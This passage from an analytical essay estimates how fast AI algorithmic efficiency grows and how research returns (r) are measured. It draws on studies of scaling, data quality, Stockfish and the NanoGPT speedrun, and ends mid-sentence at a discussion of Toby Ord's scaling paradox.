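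Growth in physical compute can also be split into higher spending and better chips. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that over the long run compute per dollar grows 1.5× a year and spending 2.5×, and conservatively puts growth in effective compute at 10× a year. On these figures, spending supplies about 40% of the growth, better hardware a little under a fifth, and efficiency the rest. Spending has grown faster lately. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings, reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending was growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. But those budgets also pay for serving customers and running experiments, so they don't measure the compute used in a single training run.

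If efficiency accounts for a 44% share of progress, progress would continue at 44% of its pace after compute stopped growing only if efficiency kept rising just as fast. There are good reasons to doubt that it would.

### Estimates from 3× to 60× a year

The figure of 3× comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, in which Anson Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. But a developer with more compute may also have better methods, and the estimated effect of one can then include the effect of the other. Ho discusses this problem in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and reports an argument by the economist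 Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, also led by Ho, reduces the problem by estimating the effect of compute within single families of models. It assumes that

*C* = *k* × ln *F* + *b*

where *C* is the capability score, *F* is training compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. Meta trained the models in each of its Llama families the same way, so *b* is roughly constant within a family and the slope gives *k*, which averages 0.168. With *k* fixed, *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the best models. Getting the same gain from compute alone would take exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times as much, so efficiency grew about 6× a year. The scores of the best models rose by 0.55 a year in total. The other 0.253 corresponds to compute growing 4.5× a year, which agrees well with direct estimates.

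The main weakness of this estimate is that it depends exponentially on *k*. With the Llama 2 models, *k* is 0.20 and efficiency grows 4× a year. With Llama 3.1, *k* is 0.12 and efficiency grows 20× a year. Including the uncertainty within each family, the range is 1× to 50× a year. The estimate for the whole industry therefore depends on how performance changed with compute in twelve models from one company.

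*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses a much larger sample of 809 models to relate each model's log-odds on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, to its training compute, developer and release period. Ten times the compute raises a score from 50% to about 69%. Methods shared across the field improved efficiency by 7.5× between two periods whose midpoints are about 1.6 years apart, or roughly 3.5× a year.

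Even so, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute, which seems to contradict a 44% share for efficiency. The difference comes mostly from how much compute grew in their data. The top model's compute rose about 5,000× because the comparison starts with Meta's Llama 2 70B and ends with GPT-4.5, although OpenAI had already released the much larger GPT-4 in March 2023. At 5× a year, compute would have risen only about 14× over the same 1.6 years, and the 7.5× from shared methods would account for more than 40% of the combined growth.

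The highest estimates come from tracking models that reached some level of capability with less training compute than any earlier model. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a line through such models from 2023 to 2025 and estimates that efficiency grew 16× to 60× a year, including gains from post-training, the training that follows pretraining.

Catching up is easier than leading, partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation alone can't produce a model better than the best existing one, so catch-up rates are weak evidence of how fast the best models would improve at fixed compute.

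Models that reach a given score with record-low training compute do so partly by luck. Mertens and colleagues find that, among models from the same developer and period, those at the 90th percentile use compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. With so wide a spread, the lowest compute used to reach a given score will fall as more models come out, even if the typical model does not improve. Comparing single pairs of models can give absurd results. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 a month later with about a fifth of the training compute. Sustained for a year, that rate would multiply efficiency by about 5¹², or more than 200 million.

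Prices provide a separate check on the cost of running models. The price of a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9× and 900× a year, depending on the benchmark and the level. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that better algorithms account for about 3× a year. It looks only at open-weight models, to limit the effect of changing profit margins, and divides out the falling price of hardware. Tadepalli gives the paper's figure for a set of graduate-level science questions as 3.22×, with a 90% interval of 1.54× to 6.75×.

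*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post, compares this estimate with Ho's early one and a guess of 4× a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The three imply halving times of 7½, 8 and 6 months. Their agreement is weaker support than it looks, because training a model and running it are different costs, and developers can trade one for the other. Training a smaller model for longer can cut running costs about tenfold, but it takes 10 to 100 times more training compute. Some of the fall in prices therefore reflects heavier spending on training.

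Ho's best guess in February 2026 was about 10× a year including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. The table shows what some of these estimates imply if physical compute grows 5× a year.

| Estimate | Performance held fixed | Efficiency growth per year | Effective compute growth per year | Share from efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | Text prediction | 3× | 15× | 41% |
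| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro score | 3.5× | 17.5× | 44% |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined benchmark score | 6× | 30× | 53% |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | Capability, with post-training | 10× | 50× | 59% |

Efficiency's share of the growth in effective compute varies much less than efficiency's own growth rate because the share depends on logarithms. Even Ho's wide interval gives shares between 30% and 71%. We can be fairly confident that the share is substantial, but the growth rate is much less certain.

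### Gains that appear only at large scale

All of these estimates treat efficiency as a multiplier that is the same for small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by trying to reconstruct the historical gains from their parts. They replaced a small transformer's modern components with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than 2×. All the changes together, including the switch to transformers from an older architecture called the LSTM, reduced it by 7.9×, although multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7×.

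Adding generous estimates of the gains from better data, tokenizers and networks that run only some of their parts for each token brings the total to 76×. Ho and colleagues' estimate implies 22,000× from 2012 to 2023.

Most of the gap closes if some methods are worth more at larger scale. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. When the losses of two methods follow power laws with different exponents, the advantage of the better method is itself a power of compute:

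advantage = *A* × *C*^*g*

Here *C* is compute, and *A* and *g* are constants. If *g* is 0.3, ten times the compute doubles the advantage. If compute grows 4× a year and nobody invents anything new, efficiency measured against the old method still grows by a factor of 4^0.3, or about 1.5, each year.

A measured efficiency gain of 3× a year would then combine a factor of 1.5 from scaling up an existing method with a factor of 2 from new methods. New methods would supply 28% of the growth in effective compute instead of 44%. If compute stopped growing, efficiency growth would immediately drop from 3× to 2× a year, even with no change in the research.

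Extending their curves to the compute levels of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues account for a total gain of 3,360×, or 2.1× a year:

- Replacing LSTMs with transformers contributes 352×.
- Correcting the balance between model size and training data contributes 3.7×. The scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues had recommended too little data for large models, and the mistake became more costly as models grew.
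- Everything else contributes 2.6×.

The architecture and the data balance both matter more at larger scale, and together they account for 88% of the gain in log terms. The remaining 2.6× gain works out to only about 9% a year over eleven years.

The measured rate also depends on the method chosen for comparison. If a developer uses more compute each year to train the same kind of transformer, one that runs only some of its parts for each token, its efficiency relative to LSTMs grows 63% a year. But it is always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so its growth relative to them is zero. A long record of exponential gains over an old method therefore doesn't guarantee growing gains over current ones.

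Gundlach and colleagues measured the effect only in very small models. Their largest LSTM had about 20 million parameters, and the extrapolation to 2023 covers roughly five orders of magnitude in compute, so a small error in an exponent would become a large error in the result. Tadepalli quotes a total of 6,930× from an earlier version of the paper, about twice the current figure. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, so scale dependence cannot explain everything. Ho thinks better data is the more likely reason for the improvement.

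### Crossing old and new data with old and new models

Patel and Han (2026) compared the two directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public dataset and a published model recipe, which specifies the architecture, optimizer and other training settings. They then trained models on combinations of recipes and datasets from different years, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 data or a 2025 recipe with 2019 data, using up to 10¹⁹ operations.

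The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The datasets start with OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 they include UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection whose makers trained a classifier to pick out text likely to improve a model. Patel and Han scored the models on a suite of ten fairly easy benchmarks, because comparing loss would be unfair when each model was trained on different text. They repeated training runs to reduce noise.

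At 10¹⁹ operations, better data improved results as much as a 12.0× increase in compute, and better models as much as a 3.7× increase. Patel and Han describe the gain from data as 3.24 times as large, which is the ratio of the two multipliers. Because the multipliers combine by multiplication, it is better to divide the credit using their logarithms, which puts data's share at about 65% of the total. The gains were also largely independent. Adding one effect for the recipe and one for the dataset explained 88% of the variation in scores, so new data helped old recipes about as much as new ones.

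Together the gains come to about 44× in six years, or 1.9× a year, whereas 3× a year would have given more than 700×. Some shortfall is expected because the experiment left out private methods and data, started after the switch to transformers, and used too little compute to show gains that appear only at large scale.

The largest training runs use at least a million times more compute than these, and the split could be quite different for them. A small model has little capacity to spare for useless text, so careful selection helps it a lot. A large model can absorb more low-quality text, and strict filtering may leave so little text that the developer has to repeat it many times, which hurts performance. Evidence from runs somewhat larger than these small ones is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at 10²⁰ to 10²² operations in which the newest dataset reportedly gave a 10×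 gain, but most older web datasets were within 3× of one another.

The experiment also understates the value of some research on models. Large training runs can fail because the updates to the network become unstable or the chips run out of memory, and much research goes into preventing these failures. A fix may add nothing at 10¹⁹ operations but make a much larger run possible. The benchmarks are easy and mostly multiple-choice, so they may miss other gains. The result is good evidence that data mattered more than recipes in small-scale pretraining, but it does not show that architecture research was unimportant.

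### Post-training and longer reasoning

Benchmark scores, unlike loss, include the benefits of reinforcement learning, but developers rarely publish how much compute they use after pretraining. An estimate based on benchmarks can therefore include these gains but omit some of the compute that produced them, which overstates the improvement in efficiency.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 by concentrating on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. GPT-5 still scores higher on the scale of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, at 2.65 against 2.09. At the average *k* of 0.168, that gap of 0.56 is equivalent to using about 28 times the compute. The Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 values of *k* give about 16 and 106 times. OpenAI released the two models only six months apart, but extrapolating the jump to a yearly rate would be misleading, because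 a company can move its effort from pretraining to post-training only once.

Part of the gain comes from models that write much more for each answer, as reasoning models do. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models improved on some science and mathematics tests by as much as a roughly tenfold increase in training compute would have allowed, which is about the gain from the switch to transformers. If a model achieves this by using ten times as many tokens, the result is usually counted as a tenfold improvement in efficiency, even though every answer takes ten times the compute. A fairer comparison would hold compute per answer fixed as well as the score.

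Compute is itself hard to measure. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) grew 4.6× in a year, while their raw calculating capacity grew 2.6×. Running agents also depends on memory and on communication between chips, so counting operations alone understated the growth in hardware capacity.

### Data that developers buy and compute for experiments

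A better way of filtering web pages is a discovery, which a developer can reuse at little cost. Problems and solutions written by paid experts are closer to an input, because getting twice as many costs roughly twice as much. Growth accounting counts both as efficiency because compute is the only input it measures. Developers spend heavily on data. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had passed $1 billion in revenue by August 2025, and Epoch AI puts data-related spending at OpenAI and Anthropic in the billions, including spending on the simulated tasks that models practise on during reinforcement learning.

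If the split that Patel and Han found also held at the frontier, efficiency growth of 3× a year would consist of about 2.1× from data and 1.5× from models. No public estimate divides the 2.1× between clever selection and purchases of data. Patel and Han's experiment cannot provide one, because it used free public text and did not test synthetic data, which developers generate with other models. As with distillation, a model's reported training compute usually excludes the compute used to generate its synthetic data.

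The formula for effective compute counts only the final training run, so it also omits the compute used for experiments. Tadepalli cites figures in which compute makes up about two-thirds of research spending and grows 3.7× a year. Counting compute as well as staff raises the growth of research inputs from about 2.4× to about 3.2× a year. This lowers any estimate of returns calculated by dividing efficiency growth by research growth.

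Small experiments are not always a good substitute for large ones. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale and then disappoint at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out the reverse risk, that researchers may reject a method whose advantage would appear only in a bigger model. If researchers have to test ideas at close to full size, each test becomes more expensive as training runs grow. Slower growth in compute would then reduce the number of new methods they find, as well as the gains from scaling up existing methods.

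## Estimating the returns to research effort

Suppose one developer triples its algorithmic efficiency every year with a research team of constant size, and another does so by tripling its research effort every year. Their efficiency grows equally fast, but the first developer gets far more from its research. Estimating *r*, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once, therefore requires a measure of effort and a rule that connects effort to efficiency.

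### The law of motion for ideas

Most estimates rely on a rule that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain the growth of productivity. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey ways of fitting it to data:

growth rate of *A* = *δ* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

Here *A* is efficiency, *R* is research effort per year and *δ* is a constant.

The exponent *λ* accounts for duplicated work, since people working at the same time often try the same ideas. If *λ* is 1, doubling the number of researchers makes efficiency grow twice as fast. If *λ* is 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to make efficiency grow twice as fast.

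The exponent *β* describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. If *β* is 1, a team that has doubled efficiency will improve it at half the previous percentage rate, unless the team grows. If *β* is 0, past discoveries don't affect this rate, so a team of constant size can keep efficiency growing exponentially.

When efficiency grows at a steady rate, the right-hand side of the equation must be constant, so *R*^*λ* has to grow exactly as fast as *A*^*β*. Write *g* for a growth rate in log points, the yearly change in the natural logarithm (a tripling is ln 3, or 1.10). Then *λg*_R = *βg*_A, and

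*r* = *λ*/*β* = *g*_A/*g*_R

Under steady growth, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of yearly research effort. This agrees with the definition based on cumulative effort, because cumulative and yearly effort grow at the same rate when both grow exponentially.

Exponentially growing research effort therefore produces a straight line in log *A* whatever the value of *r*. In each row of the table, efficiency triples every year. The last column shows how much efficiency would rise over the next three years if effort stopped growing, assuming *λ* = 1.

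| *r* | Yearly growth in effort behind the 3× | Efficiency gain over three years of constant effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9× | 2.8× |
| 1 | 3× | 4.3× |
| 2 | 1.7× | 7.0× |

Had effort kept growing, the gain would have been 27× in every row. A straight line is compatible with returns above or below one, and only data on effort can distinguish the two cases. The value one matters mainly because, in simple models, progress would speed up above it and fade below it if AI systems did all the research, but it is not a threshold while people do the research.

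### Efficiency needs the right units

Replacing *A* with *A*² doubles the estimate of *r*. If *A* triples every year, *A*² grows ninefold, so its growth in log points is twice as large while growth in research effort stays the same. Both are straight lines on a logarithmic chart, so the data are no basis for choosing between them.

Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing a form of the metric for which exponentially growing effort should eventually produce exponential growth. This rules out a score that rises linearly, but it does not help choose between *A* and *A*². That choice depends on what the estimate is for. If it is meant to measure how research feeds further research, *A* should double when something researchers can use doubles, such as the number of experiments a given set of chips can run.

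Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) extends this idea to improvements in what models can do. An improvement counts as one doubling of software if it adds as much to AI systems' total cognitive output as doubling their efficiency would. The definition is sensible but hard to apply, because it requires knowing how many copies of a weaker model would match the research output of a stronger one.

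A raw benchmark score such as the ECI is not a suitable output measure, because its zero is arbitrary and its percentage growth is therefore meaningless. Exponentiating the score fixes this, but the size of the unit is still arbitrary. Suppose research staff grows by a factor of 2.3 a year, or 0.83 log points, and the ECI rises 14 points a year. With *e*^ECI as the output, the ratio of output growth to staff growth, both in log points, is 17. With the time horizon, which doubles for about every five ECI points, the ratio is 2.3. Both ratios describe the same models and staff, and both include gains from larger training runs as well as from research.

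In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use algorithmic efficiency for the return to research. Elsewhere in their model they use *e*^ECI, and they note that the size of the resulting coefficient depends on this choice.

### A worked estimate

Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that staff at leading AI developers grew 2× to 3× a year between 2022 and 2025. With staff growing 2.3× and efficiency 3×, *r* is 1.10/0.83, or about 1.3.

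Researchers also need compute for experiments. If this compute grows 4× a year (1.39 log points) and has the same weight as staff, research effort grows by 1.11 log points a year, the average of 0.83 and 1.39, and *r* falls to about 1.0. The table shows *r* for both measures of effort at several rates of efficiency growth.

| Efficiency growth per year | *r*, counting staff only | *r*, counting staff and compute equally |
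|---|---|---|
| 2× | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3× | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 6× | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 10× | 2.8 | 2.1 |

All four growth rates are within the range of published estimates.

Cunningham and colleagues justify weighting inputs by their share of spending. Suppose a company spends equally on staff and compute, but 1% more compute would help research more than 1% more staff. The company could make faster progress on the same budget by moving money from staff to compute. A company that has found the best split has no such opportunity, so each input's share of spending equals the percentage by which research effort rises when that input rises by 1%. Developers that cannot buy all the chips they want may be far from the best split. Cunningham and colleagues reply that spending still reflects what the company believes about the value of each input.

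The right weights for staff and compute are uncertain, and the choice can move the estimate of *r* from above one to below one. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) takes its weights from US national accounts, where pay makes up about 80% of value added in research and development services. With 80% of the weight on staff and 20% on compute, efficiency growth of 3× gives an *r* of 1.16. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up only about a third of the cost of training frontier models. Putting a third of the weight on staff and the rest on compute lowers *r* to 0.91.

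Cunningham and colleagues estimate that *r* is 1, because they put the growth of both efficiency and research effort at 3× a year. They call the calculation rough. Even if research growth is held at 3×, the 95% interval around the 3× estimate of efficiency growth gives values of *r* from 0.5 to 1.7.

Research effort may also have grown much faster recently. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models had risen 100-fold in six months. If this use averaged 5% of research spending and other inputs kept growing at 3× a year, total effort would have grown about 40% faster in log points over those months. Cunningham and colleagues left this input out of their calculation because it is a poor match for efficiency growth from the early 2020s.

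### What the case studies measured

Chess is the best-documented case in Erdil and colleagues' survey. Developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, test proposed changes on a shared platform that publishes the number of tests completed each day. Erdil and colleagues used that number as the input. For the output, they converted 255 Elo measurements into an efficiency multiplier, using the rating gain that Stockfish gets from running faster. They then fitted *λ* and *β* with a model that allows for random variation and occasional jumps, such as the one in 2020 when Stockfish adopted a neural network to evaluate positions.

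The fit gave *λ* = 0.39, *β* = 0.48 and *r* = 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. There is reasonable evidence that testing had some effect. A model in which effort had no effect fitted significantly worse (*p* = 0.004), and the full model also predicted the last fifth of the data better after being fitted to the rest. But volunteers may run more tests when they see promising ideas, and the analysis does not correct for this.

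The data cannot rule out returns of one or more, and the estimate depends on how Elo gains are converted into efficiency gains. Erdil and colleagues' formula gives about 99 Elo points per doubling of efficiency, while the historical record of chess programs gives about 73 points per doubling of computing power. At the historical rate, the same Elo gains would represent more doublings of efficiency, and *r* would be 1.12. The historical figure covers many older programs and is probably less suitable for Stockfish.

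For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues knew only the average rate of improvement over the whole period. They measured effort by counting the people who wrote papers on each subject.

| Domain | Efficiency growth | Growth rates divided | Fitted *r* | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish), 2013–2024 | 55% a year | 2.4 | 0.83 | 0.58–1.07, from the standard error |
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | Doubles every 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
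| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | Doubles every 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | Doubles every 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | Doubles every 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

The reinforcement learning row measures how little practice a program needs rather than how little compute. SAT solvers look for values that make a logical formula true, and linear programming finds the best solution under linear constraints.

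One average growth rate is not enough to determine *λ*, *β* and the amount of random variation, so Erdil and colleagues combined it with a prior, a distribution of the values they considered plausible before seeing the data. The prior for *r* had a median of 1 and a 90% interval from 0.03 to 37. The data narrowed this interval considerably but were too limited to check whether the law of motion held in these fields. To calculate the narrower intervals, they assumed that it did and that author counts measured the relevant effort.

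The highest estimate has especially weak support. The two-year doubling time for SAT solvers comes from combining the usual doubling time for Moore's law with a paper's statement that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. The growth rates in the table imply that the number of SAT authors rose only about 9% a year, compared with almost 90% for computer vision, so much of the high return comes from the small measured growth in effort.

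US productivity illustrates a problem with very smooth data. From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew 1.41% a year while research inputs grew 5.15%, which gives an *r* of 0.27. But the two series are so highly correlated (0.974) that 67 years of data contain about as much information for estimating *λ* and *β* separately as three or four independent observations. Erdil and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that the measured research had no effect on productivity (*p* = 0.13). As with the historical chess and weather records, the precise ratio is weak evidence that the inputs caused the progress.

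Douglas and Verstyuk's work shows how much estimated returns depend on the choice of output. Their model relates current labor and computing inputs to AI papers, patents and benchmark results. It has no term for ideas getting harder to find, so it does not estimate *r*. Papers and patents doubled every ten years, but an index that Douglas and Verstyuk built from 8,858 combinations of tasks and datasets doubled every 2.5 to 3 years. Dividing each growth rate by the same growth in research effort would give returns three to four times as high for the index as for papers.

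Their measure of computing covers the whole US economy and assumes that AI's share of it stayed constant. They acknowledge that this share probably rose, since Nvidia's revenue rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. If AI's share grew at the same rate as Nvidia's did, computing for AI grew about 16% a year faster than their series shows.

Forethought starts from the computer-vision estimate of *r*. Post-training could raise it by up to 2×, and capability improvements that efficiency measures miss could raise it by up to 2× again, giving a range of about 1 to 4. Forethought then lowers the range to 0.5 to 2 for the case where the amount of hardware stays fixed, because past researchers had increasing amounts of compute for experiments.

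The adjustments are reasonable in direction, but their sizes are judgments. They also apply only to the older efficiency estimates, because the growth rates of 6× and 10× already include some or all of the gains from post-training. Multiplying the resulting *r* by another factor of two would count those gains twice.

### Counting effort in the NanoGPT speedrun

In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time on fixed hardware. The main track uses a model based on the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Every record comes with its code, so outsiders can see what changed. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Together they cut the training time from 45 to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. That is about 6.5× a year, at the upper end of most estimates for the whole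 industry.

*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a LessWrong post, finds that nearly all of the speedup came from needing fewer calculations, which is algorithmic efficiency in the usual sense. Other software improvements contributed a factor of only about 1.1. The starting code was already well optimised, so there was less to gain from making the same calculations run faster.

The number of records is a crude measure of effort, but by that measure returns diminished. The first 21 records, up to May 2025, brought the time down to about three minutes, and speed doubled about 0.9 times for each doubling in the number of records. From the 21st record to the 77th, speed doubled only about 0.6 times per doubling. If later records took more work than earlier ones, as seems likely, returns to effort fell further than these figures suggest.

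*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 later improvements, which saved between half a second and four seconds each and about 28 seconds altogether. They ranged from processing documents in better-aligned chunks to fetching data while other calculations were running. Such lists fit the law of motion quite well, since progress comes from many small discoveries that each remove a few percent of the remaining time.

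In July, METR (2026) put a price on effort after interviewing contributors. A further 1% improvement cost very roughly $2,500 of human labor. Converting this into *r* requires the total spent so far. If that total is *S* dollars, another $2,500 increases cumulative effort by a fraction 2,500/*S* and efficiency by 0.01, so

*r* = 0.01/(2,500/*S*) = *S*/250,000

An *r* of 1 would mean that contributors had put in $250,000 worth of work, or about $7,000 each for 36 people. An *r* of 0.6 would mean about $4,000 each. Both are plausible for a part-time project. If every 1% since the beginning had cost $2,500, the total would be about $860,000 and *r* would be 3.4, but the early gains were probably much cheaper. The price of the next improvement is useful evidence of how hard progress has become, but estimating the return also requires a record of past effort.

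Research effort is easier to measure when the research is automated. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), AI agents worked for two weeks on a track where they could change the optimizer, the training schedules, the initial settings and some other parameters. They made about 10,000 training runs and used 14,000 H200 chip-hours. The record fell from 2,990 training steps to 2,930, so each 1% reduction in steps took about 7,000 chip-hours.

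Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports later runs with 18 models. Claude Fable 5 did best, reaching 3,010 steps after 24 hours and 2,726 after 8.7 days. Prime Intellect also reports the share of the gap that each model closed, which implies a starting point of about 3,290 steps. Measured in log points, Fable 5's average daily progress after the first day was therefore about a seventh of its first-day progress. Fitting the law of motion to these figures, with *λ* set at 1 and an allowance for earlier work, gives an *r* of only about 0.05.

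Applying that number to AI research in general would be a mistake, because the agent worked within one narrow part of training and could run out of good ideas there. The human speedrunners could change almost anything and could bring in new people and newly published methods. Cunningham and colleagues similarly report that agents working on NanoGPT found cheap improvements at first but gained little after the first few thousand dollars spent on each run. Running one agent for longer is evidently a poor substitute for trying more kinds of research.

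The human record leaves out some of the research behind its progress, because contributors borrowed techniques from published papers. METR also warns that training a 124-million-parameter model probably differs greatly from training one with over 100 billion parameters, and that pretraining is only one part of AI research. But the speedrun keeps the size of the task fixed, so gains from larger training runs do not inflate the result.

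### Where the division of growth rates goes wrong

Dividing the growth rates for Stockfish gives an *r* of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. This shortcut assumes that efficiency has settled into steady growth. It overstates returns when a project starts from a low level and early effort produces unusually fast growth.

Suppose *λ* and *β* are both 1, so the true *r* is 1 and each unit of effort adds a fixed amount to efficiency. Efficiency starts at 1, the first year's work adds 1, and effort grows 20% a year. After five years efficiency is 8.4, an average growth of 53% a year. The shortcut of dividing efficiency's growth rate by effort's, both in log points, gives an *r* of 2.3. Efficiency growth falls from 100% in the first year to 33% in the fifth, and the shortcut will give the right answer only when that growth eventually approaches 20%.

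The ratio can also be too low. If a company suddenly starts hiring faster, effort growth rises at once, but efficiency growth catches up slowly. A delay between research and release also lowers the ratio when effort growth speeds up. A constant delay doesn't bias the ratio while effort grows at a constant rate, because last year's growth equals this year's. But suppose staff growth has just risen from 1.5× to 2.3× a year, the true *r* is 1.3, and research takes a year to appear in models. Efficiency is then still growing at the pace set by the earlier hiring, so the ratio is 0.6.

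Cunningham and colleagues defend the shortcut for AI by arguing that algorithmic progress has historically been smooth and steady. That is a fair defense for a rough estimate of the past, but a weaker one for 2026, when both the pace of progress and the use of AI in research appear to be changing.

Missing data on inputs may be a bigger problem. Published staff numbers include people who do no research. Epoch AI estimated that experiments and other work outside final training runs took 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, but this does not show how spending divides between compute and salaries. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the share of spending that goes to running models for research. Using total spending avoids the need to weight compute against labor, but it requires adjusting for price changes, and no standard price index covers both chips, which quickly become cheaper,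 and researchers' wages, which do not.

It is also unclear whose effort to count. A leading company uses ideas from academics and competitors, who may be growing in number more slowly than its own staff. Counting the whole field would then lower the measured growth in research effort and raise the estimate of *r*. If new recruits are less productive than existing researchers, headcount overstates the growth in effort, and the true *r* is also higher than the estimate. Leaving out experimental compute instead makes the estimate too high. These errors do not reliably cancel, and a more complex model fitted to the same inputs would not remove them.

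Experiments inside companies would help most. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving teams randomly chosen amounts of research labor and experimental compute. Because that would be expensive, they suggest instead asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice both. The answers would be guesses, but they would address the effect of changing an input, which historical growth rates alone cannot isolate.

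Some efficiency gains appear only at large scale, which also makes *r* harder to estimate. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a model in which capability is min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is algorithmic quality and *T* is training compute. Once *A* reaches *T*, better algorithms don't improve capability unless compute also grows. An *r* measured while compute was growing would therefore greatly overstate the returns to the same research with fixed compute.

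They also offer the reply that researchers may have found methods suited to large training runs because those researchers expected larger runs, and might have found different methods if compute had been fixed. The historical pattern would then partly reflect what people chose to look for. Academic groups with small budgets already do some of this work, but nobody knows whether it could advance as fast as research at the largest developers.

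Using narrow fields as stand-ins for general AI is equally uncertain. Forethought cites a broad study of algorithms in which close to half the classes showed essentially no efficiency gain over several decades, even for large problems. Fields known for their progress may therefore be unusually favorable examples. On the other hand, a narrow field may run out of ideas sooner than AI as a whole, where researchers can switch between architectures, data and post-training. Forethought also notes that preliminary internal work at Epoch AI suggested returns for language models at least as high as for computer vision. Language models are more relevant to general AI, but because this work is preliminary and unpublished, it is weak evidence.

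### Whether *r* stays constant

The law of motion assumes that *r* is the same at every level of efficiency. Ideas might instead accumulate logarithmically with effort, so that each doubling of cumulative effort produces the same number of new ideas. The implication for *r* depends on whether each idea multiplies efficiency or adds a fixed amount to it.

| Cumulative effort | Ideas found | Efficiency if each idea doubles it | *r* over the last doubling | Efficiency if each idea adds 1 | *r* over the last doubling |
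|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 3 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 4 | 16 | 1 | 5 | 0.32 |

Logarithmic returns in ideas are compatible with a constant *r* if ideas multiply efficiency. Forethought defends the standard law on this basis, arguing that when a field has many independent problems whose difficulty varies over orders of magnitude, the number solved grows roughly with the logarithm of research effort, and that an improvement in training typically saves a percentage of the compute, whatever the starting level. Forethought also points to transistors and solar panels, whose costs fell by a steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative production over several decades. Production experience differs from research, but research spending on both technologies also grew exponentially.

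If each idea added a fixed amount to efficiency, exponentially growing effort would make efficiency rise linearly over time, and its logarithm, log *A*, would bend downward. A long straight line in log *A* is therefore evidence against fixed additions, provided that effort did not grow faster and faster. A falling *r* with accelerating research can produce the same straight line as a constant *r* with steady research, so we need good data on effort to tell them apart.

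Forethought calls its evidence for a constant *r* speculative or indirect, and accepts that being wrong about this could overturn its analysis. Even defenders of the standard law expect *r* to fall eventually, because there must be a limit to what a fixed amount of hardware can do. In the speedrun, where the task and hardware stayed the same, the gain from each doubling of the number of records had already fallen by about a third from the first year to the second.

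## Translating measured progress into useful capability

Better methods reduce the resources needed to reach a given score, but reaching that score may not be useful. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Toby Ord asks how progress in language models can look so impressive over time when the returns to compute look so poor.

### A million times the compute

Ord starts from the 2020 scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, in which loss falls as compute to the power 0.05, and defines accuracy as 1/loss. Then

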